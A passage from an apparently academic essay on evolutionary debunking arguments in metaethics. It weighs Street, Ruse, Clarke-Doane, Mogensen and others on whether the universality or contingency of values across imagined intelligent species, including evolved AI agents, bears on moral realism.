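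Researchers could use simpler systems to begin testing Vallstrom's claim that evolution would favour cooperation among AIs too. A fair test would need agents that had evolved without human text, human examples or rewards for behaving well. AlphaZero, which Vallstrom cites, learned without human examples in a narrow setting, reaching superhuman strength at chess and Go after 24 hours of playing against itself. But people gave it the rules of each game and the goal of winning, and nothing in those games calls for fairness.

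The designers of the agents' world would need to fix fewer of its conditions. If they made sure that the agents met repeatedly and could recognise cheats, they would probably find reciprocity, as the mathematical models already predict. They would learn more by varying the conditions, so that relatives lived together in some worlds and the young scattered in others, as the spawners' larvae do. They would also have to decide in advance what would count as fairness. A thousand runs of one program would share its design, so separate teams would need to write their own programs.

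Finally, the agents would need a language in which they could state and dispute rules. Without one, studying them would teach us about as much as studying another social animal. We would then have to translate the language, and a translator trained on human writing might find our own concepts in it even if the agents didn't have them.

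## What universality or contingency would show about moral truth

Finding a value in every intelligent species would not settle whether it is correct, because they could all be making the same mistake. Any intelligent species on a rotating planet would probably at first believe that its sun moves around it. Some mistakes also spread because they are useful. A small animal that flees from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong that a predator is there, but it tends to live longer than one that waits to make sure. If moral beliefs spread because they hold groups together, they might spread whether or not anything is right or wrong independently of what we think.

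Contingency does not settle whether there are moral truths either, because a belief you could easily have lacked can still be true and held for good reason. You might know that your neighbour has bought a piano only because you were at the window when it arrived. Similarly, perhaps only species with a long childhood come to notice that helpless creatures matter. In that case the spawners, the imagined sea animals that never look after their eggs, would be missing a truth about their larvae.

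Evolutionary debunkers try to connect the origin of moral beliefs with whether we should trust them. Mogensen explains their arguments by distinguishing two kinds of evidence against a belief. Rebutting evidence suggests that the belief is false, while undercutting evidence weakens our grounds for the belief without suggesting that it is false, as when we learn that someone forged the letter we were relying on. Debunkers offer undercutting evidence. For example, they argue that evolution leaves us without good reason to think we have detected an independent fact that slavery is wrong, but they don't argue that slavery is permissible.

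### Ruse's argument from luck

Hopster finds two arguments against moral realism in Michael Ruse's work. In one, Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one contains objective right and wrong. Natural selection would give people the same moral feelings in both, so he concludes that objective morality explains nothing and that we can do without it. This argument would apply even if every intelligent species inevitably shared our values.

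Ruse's other argument depends on contingency:

1. According to moral realism, moral truths do not change when our beliefs do.
2. We could easily have evolved different moral beliefs, such as a duty to hate our neighbours.
3. If our actual beliefs are true, those other beliefs would have been false.
4. So even if our moral beliefs are true, they could easily have been false, and we are right only by luck.
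5. Learning that we are right only by luck, if at all, takes away our justification for the beliefs.

Ruse adds that our evolved moral beliefs may not be true even by luck. Perhaps "we really should be hating our neighbors" and evolution has led us to love them instead.

Philosophers who study knowledge call a belief safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the matter, using the same method. Ruse's second step therefore needs more than contingency, because a value can be contingent even if only a very different history would have removed it. Five million years ago our ancestors were apes that raised their young slowly, and no small change in their history would have produced an animal that released its eggs into the sea. If an intelligent species that spawned could exist, care for the young would not be universal, but it wouldn't follow that humans could easily have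 lacked it.

Whether a belief is safe also depends on what counts as the same method of forming it. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, discuss a grandmother who sees that her grandson looks well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. Her actual belief is still safe, because she formed it by looking at him, not by trusting his parents.

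It is much harder to say what method we use to form moral beliefs. If the method is to consult one's own evolved feelings, humans and spawners both use it, and at least one of them gets a false answer. If the method is to consult human feelings, the spawners use a different one, and their mistakes do not make our beliefs unsafe. Clarke-Doane and Baras know of no settled way to decide where one method ends and another begins. So even if we met the spawners, we might disagree about whether their beliefs showed ours to be unsafe.

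### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's debunking argument is the most widely discussed. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including the ones we would have after reflection.

Street begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Most people think that helping a family member is a reason to do something, and that someone who has treated you well deserves good treatment in return. She argues that creatures who thought the opposite, that helping relatives is a reason against an action or that kindness calls for injury, would leave few descendants. She thinks we inherited basic tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, rather than complete moral judgements, and that language,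 culture and reflection built on those tendencies.

The dilemma is about how this influence relates to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, selection pushed our values towards whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, regardless of which values were true. Because so many values are possible, it would be an astonishing coincidence if the useful ones were also the true ones. A realist who accepts this should conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong.

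If there is a relation, the obvious one is that our ancestors had more offspring because they could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children were more likely to feed them, and the children were more likely to survive. We can explain why that feeling spread without saying that parents really ought to feed their children. By contrast, to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe in a cliff, we have to mention the cliff, because they could have fallen off it.

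Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values. If moral truth depends on our evaluative attitudes, it is no coincidence that the attitudes evolution gave us fit that truth fairly well.

Hopster points out that Street's argument, unlike Ruse's, does not require moral values to be contingent. If evolution could only produce intelligent species that care for their young, Ruse could no longer say that we might easily have evolved without that value, but Street could still ask why the only values evolution can produce happen to be the true ones. Proof that a value is universal would therefore answer Ruse's argument but not Street's. It might even strengthen hers, because if Schloss is right that only animals much like humans could develop a morality, biology has shaped moral beliefs at least as deeply as she supposes.

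### How inevitability could help the realist

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that debunkers are wrong about which side their evidence supports. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (2015), he treats Darwin's hive-bees and Ruse's examples as a challenge to the safety of moral beliefs. A belief can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different or we could easily have believed something else.

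Most realists think the basic moral facts could not have been different. Two situations cannot differ only in that one is wrong and the other is not, so if it is wrong to hurt someone for fun, it is wrong in every possible situation of that kind. Then, if our moral beliefs are true, they are unsafe (we could easily have been mistaken) only if we could easily have had different ones. But debunkers themselves often say that natural selection made our core moral beliefs almost inevitable. People could not easily have come to think it good to kill their own children, because anyone inclined to think so would have had fewer descendants. So if our belief that this is wrong is true, it is safe. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* notes the irony that an evolutionary debunking argument may be a sign that the beliefs it attacks are safe.

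Evidence that a value is universal across species would strengthen this reply. If intelligent species with very different ancestors all came to value keeping agreements, humans would probably have valued it even if their own history had gone very differently.

Clarke-Doane and Baras also defend Modal Security, the general principle that evidence can undermine a belief without suggesting it is false only if the evidence gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. Suppose you learn that your belief came from a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. You should stop trusting the belief, and according to the principle, this is because you could easily have ended up believing the opposite.

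Ruse's two worlds raise a doubt about whether moral beliefs are sensitive to moral facts, because people would have the same moral beliefs in a world without such facts. Clarke-Doane replies that if the basic moral truths could not have been different, no such world is possible. If we imagine it anyway, many beliefs that almost nobody doubts fail the same test. For example, some philosophers deny that particles arranged in the shape of a rock make up a further thing, a rock, and if they were right, people would still believe in rocks.

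The weak point in this defence is that it assumes our moral beliefs are true. Suppose a compass is bolted to the floor of a ship that never leaves the harbour. The factory fixes every compass needle at the same point on the dial, and this one happens to point north. It could not easily have pointed anywhere else, so its reading is safe. But if you learned how the factory makes its compasses, you would have no reason left to think the needle pointed north. Street can argue that, in the same way, learning how evolution was bound to produce our values leaves us no reason to think they are true.

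Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, develop this objection. They ask how we know that our belief that promises create obligations is safe. We might reason that promises create obligations in every nearby possible world and that evolution would have led us to think so in all of them. But the first claim is itself a moral belief. Korman and Locke argue that if learning that moral facts had no part in producing our moral beliefs undermines those beliefs, it also undermines our reason for thinking them safe.

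Korman and Locke accept that the evolutionary evidence does not show our moral beliefs to be unsafe. They argue only that appealing to safety can't block the debunking argument, and that no version of Modal Security found so far blocks it without facing counterexamples. The debunker still has to show that the missing connection between moral facts and moral beliefs undermines those beliefs.

That requirement may be too strict, because numbers do not cause our beliefs about them either. Richard Joyce, another debunker, accepts that his argument would fail if it also undermined the belief that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks arithmetic is different, since we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful without assuming it is true. For example, someone hiding from one lion on the left and one on the right does better to believe there are two lions than none. Clarke-Doane answers that this explanation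 needs only a logical truth about lions, not a truth about numbers themselves. He admits that critics find this answer too narrow, because the belief was useful for counting all sorts of things. If Clarke-Doane is right, a debunker who demands a causal connection may have to give up arithmetic as well as ethics.

### Survival and pleasure as common causes

Other realists accept Street's premise and propose a third-factor account, which looks for something that explains both why we hold our moral beliefs and why they are roughly true. Similarly, a barometer can predict a storm without either affecting the other, because falling air pressure explains both. According to Hopster, David Enoch's account assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection gave us values that help us survive, so those values tend to lead us towards something good. Knut Skarsaune instead assumes that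 pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Since evolution led us to seek pleasure and avoid pain, we have come to value things that tend to be good.

Both accounts assume some moral truth at the start, which seems circular. Clarke-Doane points out that we do something similar when we explain why human eyesight is reliable, since we take for granted that there are objects to see. But those objects are also part of the explanation, because light from them reaches our eyes. In Enoch's account, the goodness of survival does not help cause our belief that survival is good.

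Hopster raises a different objection, which uses Ruse's point about contingency to support Street's argument. Stealing, cheating and refusing to do one's share can all help an animal survive, and people can get pleasure from jokes at the expense of the helpless. Evolution could have given us many different moral codes that promote survival, and most realists would call some of them false. Knowing only that survival is good is not enough to tell which codes are true, so Enoch's account does not explain why we ended up with a true one.

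The spawners show how serious this is, because the goodness of survival would explain equally well why humans and spawners each have roughly true values, even though they disagree about the larva in the drying pool. Skarsaune's account does somewhat better, because if pain is bad, the larva's pain is presumably bad too. But a spawner that avoids its own pain has no evolutionary reason to care about a larva's pain.

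Hopster therefore recommends that debunkers combine the two arguments. If a realist answers Street by linking moral truth to survival or pleasure, the debunker can reply that very different values could also have promoted survival or pleasure. If a realist answers Ruse by arguing that no very different morality could have evolved, the debunker can reply that evolution must then have deeply influenced morality, as Street says. The combination is stronger than either argument alone, but each reply relies on a different claim about evolution. A realist could try to answer each claim separately by holding that some values were inevitable and others came from reasoning.

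### Could reflection have found the truth?

Some realists reject Street's premise, a reply Hopster attributes to William FitzPatrick and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others. These realists think evolution gave us general abilities to reason and feel, and that people used those abilities to discover moral truths, much as they used general intelligence to discover truths of physics. The belief that everyone deserves equal respect became common only recently and does not obviously help anyone reproduce. If reasoning produced it, intelligent bees might reach it too, and bees that still believed in a duty to kill their brothers would have reasoned badly.

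A realist can apply this selectively. Our concern for future generations may come mostly from reflection. Preference for our own children and racial prejudice may both come from natural selection, yet the first may be right and the second wrong. Hopster grants that this strategy is promising, but thinks it requires realists to show that the best explanation of how people came to hold their moral beliefs includes the discovery of independent truths, a historical claim that may turn out to be false. Debunkers can explain the growth of moral concern by empathy, as Cofnas does, and by lessons from history and public argument. Hopster adds that people took a very long time to extend their concern to all humans, and still disagree about its limits, which is surprising if they were perceiving a fact. Realists can reply that some facts are hard to discover.

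Other intelligent species would provide evidence about this dispute, but some shared values would be much more informative than others. Suppose, for illustration, that we give even odds to the hypothesis that reflection tends to discover independent moral truths, and then learn about one other species.

| What we learn about the other species | Chance of this if reflection finds moral truths | Chance of this if it does not | New probability that reflection finds moral truths |
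|---|---|---|---|
| It values keeping agreements | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| It values helping creatures that can never repay it | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| It does not value helping such creatures | 50% | 95% | 34% |

Agreement about promises would be weak evidence of moral truth, because we would expect selection alone to produce it. If the spawners began rescuing larvae after long argument, and gained nothing by it, Street would have more to explain. This still would not prove that they had perceived an independent truth, because they might have extended to larvae a sympathy they already felt for their pupils.

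### Doubts about the evolutionary premises

Debunkers often see that a moral belief is useful and quickly conclude that natural selection produced it. Arnon Levy and Yair Levy challenge that step in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. They think most scientists who study the origins of moral norms give culture the main role in shaping the content of those norms. Like Huemer, they note that moral attitudes have changed too fast for genetic evolution to be the cause.

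They also suspect that Street chose her examples to fit her theory. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, although it is hard to see how either belief helped anyone's ancestors. Other beliefs would seem to help people reproduce, such as the belief that a man may kill his stepchildren, yet few people hold them. Street can answer that culture and reflection have led people away from their basic tendencies. That may be true, but the more culture and reflection have shaped our values, the less support she has for her claim that evolution has saturated them.

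Levy and Levy doubt that even universal agreement would show the influence of natural selection. Nearly every society restricts harming people, but societies differ greatly about whom one may harm and when. All they share may be a rule against harming others indiscriminately, which intelligent creatures could work out for themselves. Similarly, if people everywhere cover their heads in strong sun, we don't need a special adaptation to explain it. If this is right, a value could be universal across intelligent species because it is an obvious solution to a common problem. The debunker would then have to explain why solving the problem is not a way of discovering a moral truth.

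Their criticism of Joyce concerns his claim that natural selection gave humans a distinct moral sense. He cites studies in which young American children distinguished moral rules from conventions. In later studies, people in other countries drew the line in different places. Americans, for example, tended to treat rules about food and clothing as conventions, while Indians treated them as moral. Brain imaging has not found an area that is active in all moral judgements and only in those. These results make an evolved moral sense less certain, but they don't rule it out, since one ability can depend on several parts of the brain.

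Street expected some of this, and she presents her argument as conditional on a speculative account of evolution. According to Hopster, she also said that "the dilemma at hand is not distinctly Darwinian", because other causes of our values would raise the same problem if they had nothing to do with moral truth.

### Contingency of every kind

Olof Leffler takes up that suggestion in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (2023). He argues against non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are independent of us, cause nothing and can be known through rational intuition. His argument appeals to contingent influences of every kind instead of evolution, including fashion, group loyalty, emotion and reasoning from mistaken values.

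Leffler's dilemma has the same form as Street's. If these influences have no relation to the moral facts, they have almost certainly led us away from them. If they lead us towards the facts, a realist needs to explain how, and Leffler thinks any such explanation will be worse than its rivals. One rival explanation is that growing trade leads countries to think better of each other and so makes them more peaceful. We could test this by checking whether peace follows trade. Huemer's explanation, that wise reformers intuited the truth and others learned it from them, does not predict when or where this will happen.

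This version avoids some of the objections to Street. It does not require natural selection to explain recent changes in moral attitudes, and it leaves less room for a third factor, since the goodness of survival cannot explain why a moral fashion should be true. But Leffler defines a contingent influence as one that does not reliably connect our attitudes with the independent moral facts. Contingent influences are therefore unreliable by definition, and the argument depends on showing that they explain most of our moral beliefs. Showing that we learned those beliefs from other people is not enough. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because someone told them, and the belief is reliable because astronomers had good evidence. Huemer thinks moral reformers had something similar, so the dispute again depends on whether they did.

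The argument also does not apply to other forms of realism. Some realists identify moral facts with ordinary facts that can have effects, such as facts about suffering. They can say that slavery ended partly because it was bad. Leffler assumes that there has been moral progress, so he is not arguing that we know nothing about morality.

Culture can make moral beliefs less safe than biology does. If MacAskill is right that the abolition of slavery depended on an unusual campaign, people with the same genes could easily have gone on accepting slavery. The belief that slavery is wrong would then be less safe than the belief that parents should feed their children. Clarke-Doane and Baras allow that if the true explanation of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, we have a reason to doubt that they are safe. Most people are at least as sure that slavery is wrong as they are of any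 duty to their own children, so they must either accept that some of their firmest convictions are unsafe or doubt that safety is what matters.

### Disagreement with species that do not exist

Mogensen thinks the usual debunking arguments fail, including those that rely on the usefulness of moral beliefs, but he offers another based on disagreement. If an equally thoughtful species disagreed with us about a basic value, we would have some reason to be less confident in that value. He argues that we may have the same reason even if no such species exists.

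The philosopher Roger White objected to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that someone could always disagree with us, whether we are right or wrong, so the mere possibility of disagreement is not evidence of a mistake. Mogensen accepts this, but distinguishes the mere possibility of disagreement from cases where someone would have disagreed with us if an irrelevant event had not intervened.

In one of his examples, you have dinner with seventeen experts at mental arithmetic. You calculate that each person owes $43, but the others all get $45, so you should doubt your answer. Now suppose you foresee their answer and use a ray gun to make them agree with you before they work it out. Nobody disagrees with you, but you should be just as doubtful, because you know what they would have said. Similarly, suppose a gun handle cannot hold fingerprints, but we somehow know that Bob's would be on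 it if it could. We then have as much evidence against Bob as if we had found his fingerprints.

For moral values, the irrelevant event might be an asteroid that wiped out a lineage whose descendants would have become intelligent and seen nothing wrong with letting larvae suffer. If we knew this had happened, Mogensen's principle would require us to treat their disagreement as if it were real, because the asteroid has no bearing on whether they would have been right.

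We know what the diners would have said, but we can only guess what a missing species would have believed. If Schloss is right that such a species could not have evolved, its absence is not an accident and the principle does not apply. We would also need to count the missing species that would have agreed with us, because one dissenting species among a hundred should worry us much less than fifty. To know how much weight to give disagreement, we therefore need an estimate of p, the share of intelligent species that hold the value, and we have been unable to find one.

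The cause of a disagreement also affects how confident you should be. Mogensen borrows an example in which you see a friend sitting at the lunch table and your flatmate sincerely says that she isn't there. One of you must be hallucinating. You can reasonably suspect your flatmate, because you know more about your own recent health than about his. If you knew as much about his health as about your own, you should be far less confident that he is the one hallucinating.

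Humans have no such advantage over the spawners. We might say that spawners ignore larvae because evolution never gave them any feeling for the young. They could reply that evolution made humans sentimental about infants because human infants need so much care. Each explanation discredits the other side only if we already know whose feelings reveal the truth. We can't find that out in a brute disagreement by looking for a false belief or faulty reasoning.

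Mogensen's argument, unlike Street's, would lose its force against any value that proved universal, because hardly any species, actual or merely possible, would reject that value. The argument would still apply to values that vary between species.

### Four possible outcomes

What we could conclude from universality or contingency depends on whether moral realism is true. The alternative to realism in the table below is Street's anti-realism, on which moral truths depend on what someone would value after making their values consistent. On that view, the spawners could be right by their standards to ignore a larva, while we would be right by ours to rescue it. Ruse, who is more sceptical, thinks the apparent objectivity of morality is an illusion that helps us cooperate. If he is right, universal agreement would only mean that every intelligent species had the same illusion.

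| Outcome | What we could reasonably conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The value is universal and realism is true | We do not hold the value merely because of an accident in human history. We could be more confident in it if holding it brings no advantage. | Why evolution or reasoning led every species to the truth |
| The value is contingent and realism is true | If another species rejects the value, one of us is mistaken. We should be less confident if we could easily have agreed with them and cannot find an independent fault in their thinking. | Which species is mistaken |
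| The value is universal and anti-realism is true | We could rely on the value as common ground with almost any species we met. | Whether a rational being that lacked the value would have any reason to adopt it |
| The value is contingent and anti-realism is true | We could keep the value and act on it, but could not accuse a consistent species without it of missing a moral fact. | How to settle a conflict when neither species has made a mistake |
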